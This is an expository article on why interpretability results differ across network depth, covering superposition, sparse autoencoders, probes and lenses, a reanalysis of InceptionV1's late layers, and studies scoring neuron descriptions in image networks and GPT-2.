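# Why interpretability results vary across network depth

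## Layers, features and the ways interpretability is measured

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside the network as well as its behaviour. A network computes in layers, numbered from 0 at the input, and each layer transforms the numbers produced by the layer before it. The numbers at a layer for a given input are called its activations. Researchers can explain some layers far better than others. The layers they can explain best differ between networks and, within a single network, depend on the kind of measurement they use.

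### How an input passes through the layers

In a convolutional network, which processes images, each unit computes a weighted sum over a small window of the previous layer, for example five positions by five. A nonlinear function, ReLU, then replaces any negative result with zero. The same weights apply at every position, so a unit that detects a curve detects it wherever it appears. Much early interpretability work concerned InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed its computation from layer to layer by reading the weights. Early layers contain line detectors and crude curve detectors. A more refined curve detector in a later layer has positive weights to the crude ones of similar orientation, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights to those of opposite orientation. In later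 layers, detectors for circles and three-dimensional shapes use the curve detectors, and a car detector combines window detectors in the upper part of its field with wheel detectors in the lower part. The network detects dog heads over several layers. It processes left-facing and right-facing heads along two paths that inhibit each other, then joins the paths in units that respond to both.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents everything that follows as a series of additions to this vector. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice.

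Attention comes first and moves information between positions. For the current position, each attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. If h is the residual stream before the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

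h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream after layer 12 equals the embedding plus the outputs of layers 0 to 12. Information that one layer computes can therefore stay readable for many layers, whether or not the model still uses it.

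Models have different numbers of layers, so layer 12 of one is not comparable to layer 12 of another. Relative depth, a layer's index divided by the index of the last layer, gives a common scale. If layers are numbered from 0, layer 12 of a 26-layer model is at 12/25, or 48% of the way through. Layer 12 of a 42-layer model is at 12/41, or 29%, and the closest match to the smaller model's layer 12 is layer 20. Comparing layers this way assumes that a deeper model stretches the same computation evenly over more layers, which may not be true.

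### Neurons, features and superposition

In transformers, Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the values inside the MLP just after the nonlinear function. That function acts on each value separately, so each may have its own meaning. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so a single number in the residual stream need not mean anything. Some individual neurons do have clear meanings, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

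A feature is a property that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives approximately "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" acts as a gender direction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition, that strengthening or weakening the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. It also cites counterexamples to the idea that every feature is a straight direction, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces.

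Many neurons don't correspond to a single feature. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle shape common to them all. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The connections between them are hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, their connection stands for 25 possible relations.

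The superposition hypothesis proposes that such neurons arise because networks store more features than they have neurons, using directions that overlap slightly. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Because of the overlap, an active feature looks like faint activity in several others, but this error is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

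Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a very small network, which had to compress five features into two numbers and then rebuild all five, with a ReLU at the end. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more than two, and the ReLU removed part of the interference between them. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more than two, however rare the features were. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks. Olah and colleagues found a suggestive case in a real network, InceptionV1, which builds a clean car detector in one layer and then spreads the car feature over neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs.

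Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues considered a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the neuron that fires for two inputs, even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and researchers disagree about whether it explains why the late layers of image networks are hard to interpret.

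A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to separate features that share neurons. It rewrites the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training balances the error in the rebuilt activations against a penalty on the activity of the dictionary units, which keeps most units at zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 units in detail. This dictionary has eight units for every neuron, so features that share a neuron, such as Korean text and HTTP requests, can have separate units.

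Barez and colleagues report that 10–50% of the dictionary may almost never activate in a poorly tuned SAE, and that many of the features that do appear may play no causal role. Comparing layers is also difficult because researchers commonly train a separate SAE for each one and vary the dictionary size. According to their survey, dictionaries are usually two to four times the width of the activations for the early residual stream, and eight to sixteen times for the late one. Some of the difference between an early and a late layer may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the model.

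### Four kinds of measurement

Suppose that a neuron is active whenever a text mentions the colour blue. An input-side description states what activates it. A person or a language model reads the passages on which the neuron was most active and proposes a description, such as "the word blue". The input-side score measures how well this description predicts the neuron's activation on other text. It does not measure how the rest of the network uses that activation. The most active passages can also be misleading if the neuron has another meaning at weaker activation. Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors with photographs, synthetic drawings and a hand-written replacement circuit, among other methods, and still could not rule out a rare secondary trigger.

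Output-side measurements test a unit's effect by raising, lowering or deleting its activation and recording how the output changes. Raising the activation of the neuron for blue, for example, should make words connected with blue more probable. The output-side score measures how well a description predicts such changes. Bricken and colleagues want a good feature's descriptions to be consistent on both sides, but a unit can easily pass only one of the two tests. An effect on the output also doesn't reveal the steps that lead to it. A null result is weak evidence too, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, leaving the output unchanged.

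Steering applies this kind of test to a whole direction. While the model runs, researchers add a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h at some layer, so that h becomes h + αv. They often compute v as the average activation over examples of one behaviour minus the average over examples of the opposite behaviour. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has a causal influence at that layer. Barez and colleagues caution that the vector may disturb several features at once, and that a direction which works for one task or model may fail for another.

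A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a layer's activations. Researchers collect activations for examples with known labels, fit one weight to each number in the activation vector, and test the probe on new examples. This shows whether the probe can easily read the information from that layer. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information, because it may detect something that is only correlated with the property or left over from an earlier layer. It can also fail when the information is present but in a form that no linear classifier can read. As a safeguard, researchers can train the same probe on random labels, which is called a control task. If it does nearly as well on these, its accuracy on the real labels reflects its own capacity to fit data.

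Researchers usually score a probe used as a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise at the threshold used in practice.

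A lens translates an intermediate activation into the output words it points towards. The logit lens, the simplest kind, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the twenty most likely continuations at layer 6 but rank first only at the end. Because the unembedding matrix fits the format of the last layer, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently, gibberish from an early layer can mean either that the model has no candidate words yet or that the lens cannot read them. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by matching the model's final prediction. This helps with the format, but the lens then tends to show the eventual answer instead of the intermediate steps. The newer Jacobian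 lens estimates how an activation influences later outputs. All three lenses show single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write may appear only as a fragment. The logit and tuned lenses also do not test whether later layers use the information they display.

### The expected order of processing

Image networks are usually expected to detect edges in early layers and objects in later ones. The description of InceptionV1 fits this pattern, and Barez and colleagues trace it back to visualisations of the older network AlexNet. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in several other image networks, but they called their evidence for a general rule anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of low-level features.

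Language models are expected to process word forms first, then meaning, then the choice of the next word. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, developed this into a hypothesis of four stages after deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in the GPT-2 and Pythia model families. The models usually kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. In the first stage, detokenization, attention to nearby tokens joins pieces into words and names. In the second, feature engineering, probes for meaning improve quickly, while the logit lens shows little progress towards a next token. In the third, prediction ensembling, which begins about halfway through the model, many neurons raise the probability of particular tokens. In the fourth, residual sharpening, which occurs in the final layers, neurons that lower the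 probability of tokens outnumber those that raise it.

Detokenization has since received the closest study. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that some of it is visible in a model's weights, without running the model on any text. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced it through twelve models. In one early layer, a few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of the word, and the MLP combines this signal with the piece already there. A single direction at the right depth predicted whether the joining would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 in natural text. The process was concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers. Its position in that range depended on how the model encodes word order, not on the model's size, so even this well-supported stage has no fixed relative depth.

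Lad and colleagues offer the four stages tentatively. The boundaries are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and particular kinds of token may follow a different sequence. The models they studied have at most 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. They also used different methods to identify different stages, with deletion for detokenization, probes for feature engineering, and lens readouts and counts of neuron types for the rest. Part of the apparent sequence could therefore reflect the change of method.

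Measurements at several depths can test the expected order as a hypothesis about interpretability. If it holds, input-side descriptions should work best near the input and output-side descriptions near the output. Probes for meaning should approach full strength by the middle of the network, and logit-lens readouts should become sensible only after that point. It would count against the hypothesis if a network's last layers were as easy to describe from the input side as its first, or if probes for meaning succeeded only close to the output.

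## Image networks: late layers of InceptionV1 and later models

For years InceptionV1 was the standard example of a network that becomes harder to interpret with depth. Researchers could check its early curve detectors against the weights, while the neurons near the output seemed to combine unrelated things. Researchers thought people could understand about 5% of the last-layer neurons, according to the Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*). In October 2026 one of the scientists behind this view withdrew it, attributing the apparent difficulty to the network's design and the tools of the time. Studies of other image networks also differ on how depth affects interpretability. Two find late layers easier to describe than early ones, one finds the best score near the middle, and an experiment with more than 1,900 people finds no consistent trend.

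InceptionV1 has nine main blocks, labelled 3a to 5b. The neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is number 55 in block 4e, the seventh block. Superposition could explain why such neurons appear late. Small test networks represent more features than they have neurons only when each feature is rare. Edges and curves occur in almost every photograph, but a particular breed of dog or type of car occurs in very few. If this explanation is right, mixing should increase with depth. The mixtures should also be arbitrary, because any two features that almost never occur together can share a neuron with little interference. A list of the things that excite a neuron would then be a poor guide to its function.

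### Cammarata's reanalysis

Nick Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In*, which made the cat and car neuron famous. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. His working hypothesis is that architectural problems made the later layers overflow and that weak interpretability tools made the result look incoherent.

Cammarata supports the architectural claim by retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with the kind of changes that designers of image networks have made since 2014. These changes help deep layers learn, and designers made them for reasons unrelated to interpretability. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. In the improved version, they found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, and the rest of the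 network was broadly interpretable too.

The essay's summary treats the faults as a group, but InceptionV1's lack of residual connections, a well-known difference from its successors, suggests how a layer might overflow. Residual connections let a block add to its input instead of replacing it. Without them, 高 points out, signals have no way around block 3b. The same is true of the late blocks, so each must pass on everything the final classifier needs while also computing something new. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, does have residual connections, and 高 reports that more than 99% of its last-layer neurons were readable with the new methods.

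The early descriptions of these neurons came from feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. The optimiser can reach a high activation by adding details that are incidental to what the neuron detects. Whiskers and fur were easy to add because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs. According to 高, Cammarata's team tuned the procedure so that the image raises the activation the way real photographs do. They also examined each neuron's negative pole, the inputs that suppress it most.

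With these methods, the cat and car neuron appears to detect V shapes. It activates for the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the tapering front of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in which a car detector feeds neurons that mostly detect dogs. He and Chris Olah had thought the network stored the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. His team has now used AI agents to trace the signal and cut individual connections. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, and send their output to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata found no later neuron that recovers the car from this combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

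Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation instead of superposition. In this theory, a neuron extends to related things during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. He gives the example of a neuron that begins by detecting fields of yellow rapeseed flowers. It might extend to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs that stand in such fields and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step had a reason. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers were messy again, but the least legible neurons he could find had spread to related things. If recursive generalisation is right, researchers should be able to find a path between the things that share a neuron by watching it develop, whereas superposition doesn't require such a path.

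Superposition predicts that neurons in smaller networks will mix unrelated concepts more. But Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The small ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. In a more extreme test, he cut block 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected round shapes.

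These results depend on what the team counted as interpretable. They looked at what excites and suppresses a neuron, proposed a description and, in disputed cases, tested it by cutting connections. The 99–100% figure is the share of neurons they considered easy to interpret, not an input-side score on unseen images. Cammarata discusses the problem for language models, where his percentages change with how he treats weak activations and how he defines "one thing". He advises treating any single score for a network's cleanliness as a rough guide.

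### What a defender of superposition can reply

The new description of the cat and car neuron is open to challenge because it is so broad. Many photographs contain a V shape somewhere, and a category that includes foxes, flames and fireboats could have been fitted to the examples afterwards. Drawings of plain V shapes would be a good test, like the synthetic curves that Olah and colleagues used on their curve detectors. If the description is right, the drawings should activate the neuron without any animal or vehicle present, and a cat's face with a rounded outline should not activate it.

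Someone who accepts the retraining result could still argue that superposition made the original network's late layers hard to interpret. If the old architecture wasted much of its capacity, those layers were short of usable neurons, which is when superposition should appear. Better training would then have removed both the shortage and the superposition. Cammarata answers this with the smaller networks, which are short of neurons but still interpretable.

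The test with ten neurons is weaker support than it looks, however, because block 3b comes early, and curves and circles appear in most photographs. When features are active most of the time, the superposition hypothesis predicts that a network will keep the most important ones and drop the rest. Shrinking a late block in the same way would distinguish the theories better, because features there are rare. The 300-fold range of sizes does include late layers, but a defender of superposition could reply that different kinds of car look alike, so a small network loses little by merging them and may not need to represent unrelated things together.

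SAEs provide evidence on the other side, even in InceptionV1's early layers, where the individual neurons had already seemed clear. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), SAEs trained on these layers found new curve detectors that filled some of the gaps in the orientations covered by the known ones. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with a more uniform meaning. It is hard to see why SAEs would find missing members of a well-studied family if the neurons were already the right units. According to 高, Cammarata replies that SAE features respond to a range of inputs several times wider than the original neurons do, and that SAEs may create some of the structure they appear to discover. Both findings can be true, because an SAE may learn a few useful new features among many vague ones.

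Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as in Bricken and colleagues' example of a single neuron. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. The features may lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, the network may represent them nonlinearly, or the representation may be compositional, with no separate features. The cat and car neuron was therefore not sufficient evidence for superposition. Likewise, clean neurons do not rule out superposition elsewhere in a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference.

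Other critics object to how far the essay generalises. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both objections mainly concern the essay's claims about language models. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers this subject, as does a separate study of Llama 3.1, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026).

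In the retraining result, two networks of the same size were trained on the same data, but one's last layer was far easier for people to read than the other's. Being close to the output therefore cannot be enough to make a layer unreadable, a narrower conclusion than the essay's title. The result depends on one team's judgement of its own descriptions, so it matters whether people without a stake in the answer see the same difference.

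### A matching test with human participants

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had already run a test of this kind on nine networks. These included GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), ConvNeXt, several versions of ResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections) and two vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and process them as a language model processes tokens. The researchers tested 767 units, about 84 from each network. They selected each one by picking a random layer and then a random unit within it, so that wide late layers would not dominate the sample.

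Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to choose which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were ImageNet photographs in one condition and feature visualisations in the other. A unit's interpretability score was the proportion of correct answers, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Thirty people judged each unit, and the researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

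With photographs as references, all nine networks scored about 0.8. ConvNeXt and the ViT trained on ImageNet scored slightly lower than the much older GoogLeNet, and the researchers found no benefit from larger networks or more training data. Feature visualisations helped people less than photographs did in every network where the team tested both.

To examine depth, Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the scores of the units in each layer and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between layer position and score. This puts the layers in order twice, by position and by score, and measures how well the two orders agree. For n layers without ties the formula is

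ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks. Suppose that five successive layers score 0.70, 0.80, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90. Only the second and third are out of order, each by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value near zero means that position says little about the score.

In most of the networks, a unit's relative depth had no substantial correlation with how well people could interpret it, even though units within a single network differed considerably. The exceptions were a ResNet and a ViT trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions. Both showed strong and highly significant correlations, with higher interpretability scores in later layers. The correlations were much smaller when the same two architectures were trained on ImageNet.

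Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones. Their CLIP networks learned from 400 million images, compared with about 1 million for the ImageNet versions. But the CLIP networks also learned from captions instead of class labels, which could explain the difference instead, and two networks are a small sample. The lack of a trend in the other networks is also inconclusive. ResNet-50 has more than fifty convolutional layers, so 84 units leave only one or two per layer, and averages over so few units could hide a moderate trend.

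The scores of about 0.8 apply to the easiest version of the task, in which the new photographs came from the extremes of a unit's activation. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than almost all others. Performance dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell close to chance. Activations tapered off smoothly with no second peak, so these photographs did not come from a separate mode of the unit's behaviour.

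This makes the 99–100% figure harder to accept without qualification, because a neuron can look clear at its strongest activations and much less clear slightly below them. However, Zimmermann and colleagues noticed that the best settings for feature visualisation varied with the network and the unit's location, and sometimes between two units in the same layer. So fixed settings, which earlier researchers had tuned for GoogLeNet, could create false differences between layers, as Cammarata argues. Giving his improved visualisations to participants in the matching task would test both points.

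### Scores for automatic descriptions

Automatic methods replace the participant's choice with a description in words, and on ResNets their scores mostly rise towards the output. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, tested these descriptions by generating pictures from them. If a method describes a neuron as detecting submarines, an image generator produces submarine pictures, and the researchers compare the neuron's activation on these with its activation on ordinary photographs. They calculated an AUROC and the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation on the ordinary photographs. As a check, they tested output neurons, whose correct labels are known. For ResNet-18, the average AUROC was 0.98 for the true labels and 0.47 for random labels.

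ResNets group their layers into four stages. Kopf and colleagues took 50 random neurons from each stage of ResNet-18 and 50 from its output layer, and scored four methods' descriptions of them. Scores generally rose towards the later layers on both measures, though less clearly for AUROC. The two better methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, had fairly high AUROCs throughout, while MILAN and FALCON stayed near chance. Some of the steeper rise in the other measure could come from differences between the neurons rather than better descriptions. A late neuron that is inactive on nearly every ordinary photograph has a small standard deviation, so a correct description produces a very large difference. An early neuron that is moderately active on most photographs cannot reach a difference that large, even with a perfect description.

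Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, used descriptions that can contain several concepts with different weights. For an image x, the predicted activation is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the estimated probability that the image contains concept c. A neuron might have the description "2 × dog + 1 × pet", for instance. One image-and-text model helps to find the concepts, of which there can be at most ten, and a different one predicts activations from the finished description. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on 10,000 unseen images, including the many that barely activate the neuron.

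In ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.23 in the first stage, 0.22 in the second, 0.27 in the third and 0.38 in the fourth. In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, it rose from 0.26 to 0.44. Even the best of these descriptions capture little of a neuron's effect. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the activations of last-stage ResNet-50 neurons with the predicted ones, the average score was only 0.07. A score of 0 means the prediction is no better than using the neuron's average activation, and 1 means the network's loss is unchanged.

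The ViT results depend on the type of unit. From the second-to-last block of ViT-B/16 to the last, the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.35 for MLP neurons but fell from 0.26 to 0.15 for single coordinates of the residual stream. The fall may not reflect depth alone, because the researchers averaged over all image patches in the second-to-last block but used only the summary token, which feeds the classifier, in the last. Some MLP neurons in ViTs scored above 0.9, higher than anything in the convolutional networks, while others never activated and lowered the average.

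Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a different pattern in DINO, a ViT that learned from images without labels. They trained SAEs on its activations for photographs of birds, divided each photograph into a four-by-four grid, and had one model caption every square. A language model read the captions and the activation in each square for five images that strongly activated an SAE feature, and proposed a description of the feature. It then used the description to predict activations in ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is again the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

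The SAE features scored 0.30 at layer 2, 0.40 at layer 5, 0.30 at layer 8 and 0.35 at the final layer. These scores peak at layer 5 and don't decline steadily with depth, although Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more interpretable. They also measured how similar the images that activate each feature are to one another, and layer 2 scored highest. The description score also depends on the language model used. At the final layer, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 across six versions of Google's Gemma, a wider spread than between layers.

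Without an SAE, DINO's own coordinates scored 0.30, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.28 at the same four layers. The early values mean little because the correlation is undefined when the predicted and actual activations are all zero. This happened for 181 of the 200 coordinates at layer 2, compared with two at the final layer. The highest score, 0.30, is therefore based on about 19 coordinates.

### Why the depth curves disagree

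| Study | Units | Basis of the score | Change towards the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Single units in nine networks | People match a photograph to the images that excite the unit | No clear trend in most networks; a rise in two CLIP networks |
| Kopf and colleagues | Neurons in ResNet-18 | The neuron's response to pictures generated from its description | Rise |
| Oikarinen and Weng | Neurons in ResNet-50 | Prediction of activations on whole images | 0.23, 0.22, 0.27, 0.38 |
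| Oikarinen and Weng | Residual-stream coordinates in the last two blocks of ViT-B/16 | Prediction of activations on whole images | 0.26, 0.15 |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | SAE features in DINO | Prediction of activations in each square of an image | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, 0.35 |

Much of the rise in the ResNet scores probably comes from the vocabulary of the description methods, which draw heavily on class names and common nouns. These words suit a neuron that detects dogs better than one that detects a fine diagonal texture. Oikarinen and Weng tested two versions of their method. The first used only ImageNet's class names and broader categories such as "mammal", and scored 0.10 in the first stage of ResNet-50 and 0.29 in the last. The second added thousands of nouns and the labels of a dataset that covers colours, materials and textures, and scored 0.23 and 0.38 in the same stages. The early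 score more than doubled, while the late one rose by less than a third. The versions also differed in how they determined whether a concept was present, so vocabulary may not account for the whole change. But if a better description method closes much of the gap between early and late layers, the gap is at least partly due to the method rather than the network.

Image generators have the same difficulty with low-level features. Kopf and colleagues note that MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into a useful picture. A low score may therefore mean that the neuron was misdescribed or that the generator failed. Chiaburu and colleagues told their captioning model to describe textures, shapes and colours. Their language model therefore had many words for the properties that early layers detect but few names of objects, which could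 help explain why the final layer did not rank first.

The size of the region also matters. Both ResNet studies averaged a neuron's activation over the whole image, which hides where an early neuron was active. Oikarinen and Weng give this as one reason for their low scores in early layers, along with the difficulty of describing the neurons' functions in words. The grid in the DINO study preserves some information about location.

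The matching task removes this disadvantage for early layers because participants can see that a photograph shares a texture with the reference images without having a word for it. Participants can also succeed on mixed neurons. If a neuron's nine reference images show cat faces and car fronts, a participant can correctly choose a new photograph of a cat without working out what cats and cars have in common. This is how GoogLeNet could do as well as its successors in the matching task even though researchers had found almost nothing they could name in its last layer.

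Descriptions that list several concepts are similarly lenient. In ResNet-50, late neurons were easier to predict, but the average description grew from 3.3 concepts in the first stage to 4.7 in the last. One neuron in the last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, and its description includes snowmobiles, skis and sleds. Oikarinen and Weng say that it has two distinct roles. Cammarata might see the response to dogs as an offshoot of the response to snow, linked by sled dogs. The description would get the same score under either interpretation, so a high score in a late layer doesn't show whether the neurons there are mixed.

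The studies also differ in how much of a neuron's activity they test. Oikarinen and Weng deleted each neuron in ResNet-50 and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. The 10% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 15% of its total effect in the first stage, but 39% in the last. A description based on those images therefore leaves out more of an early neuron's effect than of a late neuron's. Any test that uses only those images, including the easy version of the matching task, will make early layers look more interpretable than a test on all images would.

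Finally, the units are not equivalent. Single coordinates of a residual stream need not mean anything, so their low scores in the last block of ViT-B/16 are little evidence about the MLP neurons in the same block. With SAE features, the score also depends on the quality of each layer's dictionary, so the peak at DINO's layer 5 could come from the network or from the SAE that Chiaburu and colleagues trained there. Retraining the SAEs at each layer from different random starting points would help to show which, since a peak that comes from the network should appear with each new dictionary.

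## GPT-2 neurons: explanation scores and neuron types by layer

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) tested Cammarata's proposal that GPT-4 could write descriptions of neurons. It covered all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity poorly, and those for later layers did worse. The decline resembles the earlier account of InceptionV1, but in a language model it has another possible cause. Near the output, a neuron's effect on the next word may be easier to describe than the inputs that activate it.

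### Explain, simulate, score

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 64-token passages from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, reused these records and summarise the procedure. In the first step, GPT-4 saw the five passages with a neuron's highest activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. In the second, GPT-4 received only the description and a passage, and simulated the neuron by predicting its activation at each token. In the third, the researchers calculated the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real ones a:

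r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

where s̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose that GPT-4 has described a neuron as "days of the week" and simulates it on a sentence of six tokens:

| | The | shop | opens | Monday | and | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Real | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The score is 60 / √(133.3 × 48) = 60/80 = 0.75. The imaginary neuron gets this score even though it barely responds to Friday, and very few neurons in GPT-2 XL scored as high. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so simulated values of 5 instead of 10 would give the same score.

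Explanation scores also depend on the choice of passages. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, point out that most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain few passages that activate a given neuron. The team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages.

Nearly all the published scores are correlations, because a more demanding test, ablation scoring, took a lot of compute and the OpenAI team found correlation a reasonable proxy for it. In ablation scoring, researchers overwrite a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. They divide this change by the change caused by fixing the neuron at its average activation, then subtract the result from 1, so a perfect simulation scores 1. Oikarinen and Weng later used the same scale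 in a similar test on ResNet-50.

### Low scores, falling with depth

In its announcement, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Pichat and colleagues give the average score as about 0.15. OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, but a few neurons were more intricate. One responded to "together" only after "get", another to "had" in hypothetical sentences, and a third to breaks in a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 5.

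GPT-4's limitations account for only part of this. Descriptions written by people scored higher than GPT-4's but still scored poorly. Asking GPT-4 to look for counterexamples and revise its descriptions helped somewhat. Training models with a different activation function also raised the scores, an early sign that architecture affects how interpretable neurons are.

Scores fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models, and it suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Within GPT-2 XL, both Pichat and colleagues and Atkinson and Feucht report that scores decline with depth. The only layer average either account gives is 0.147, for layer 10. That layer is 21% of the way through the model, and its score is already close to the overall average. If scores fall from each layer to the next and both averages use the same kind of passage, the ten earlier layers must be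 further above the overall average, on average, than the 37 later ones are below it. The steepest part of the decline would then be in the first fifth of the network.

Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar decline in BERT, an older language model. A method called SASC summarised the short phrases that most activated a unit, then measured the unit's response to new text written to fit the summary. The units were dictionary features instead of neurons, but their scores also got worse in later layers. The decline is therefore not limited to GPT-4's descriptions or to single neurons, although both methods describe units by their inputs.

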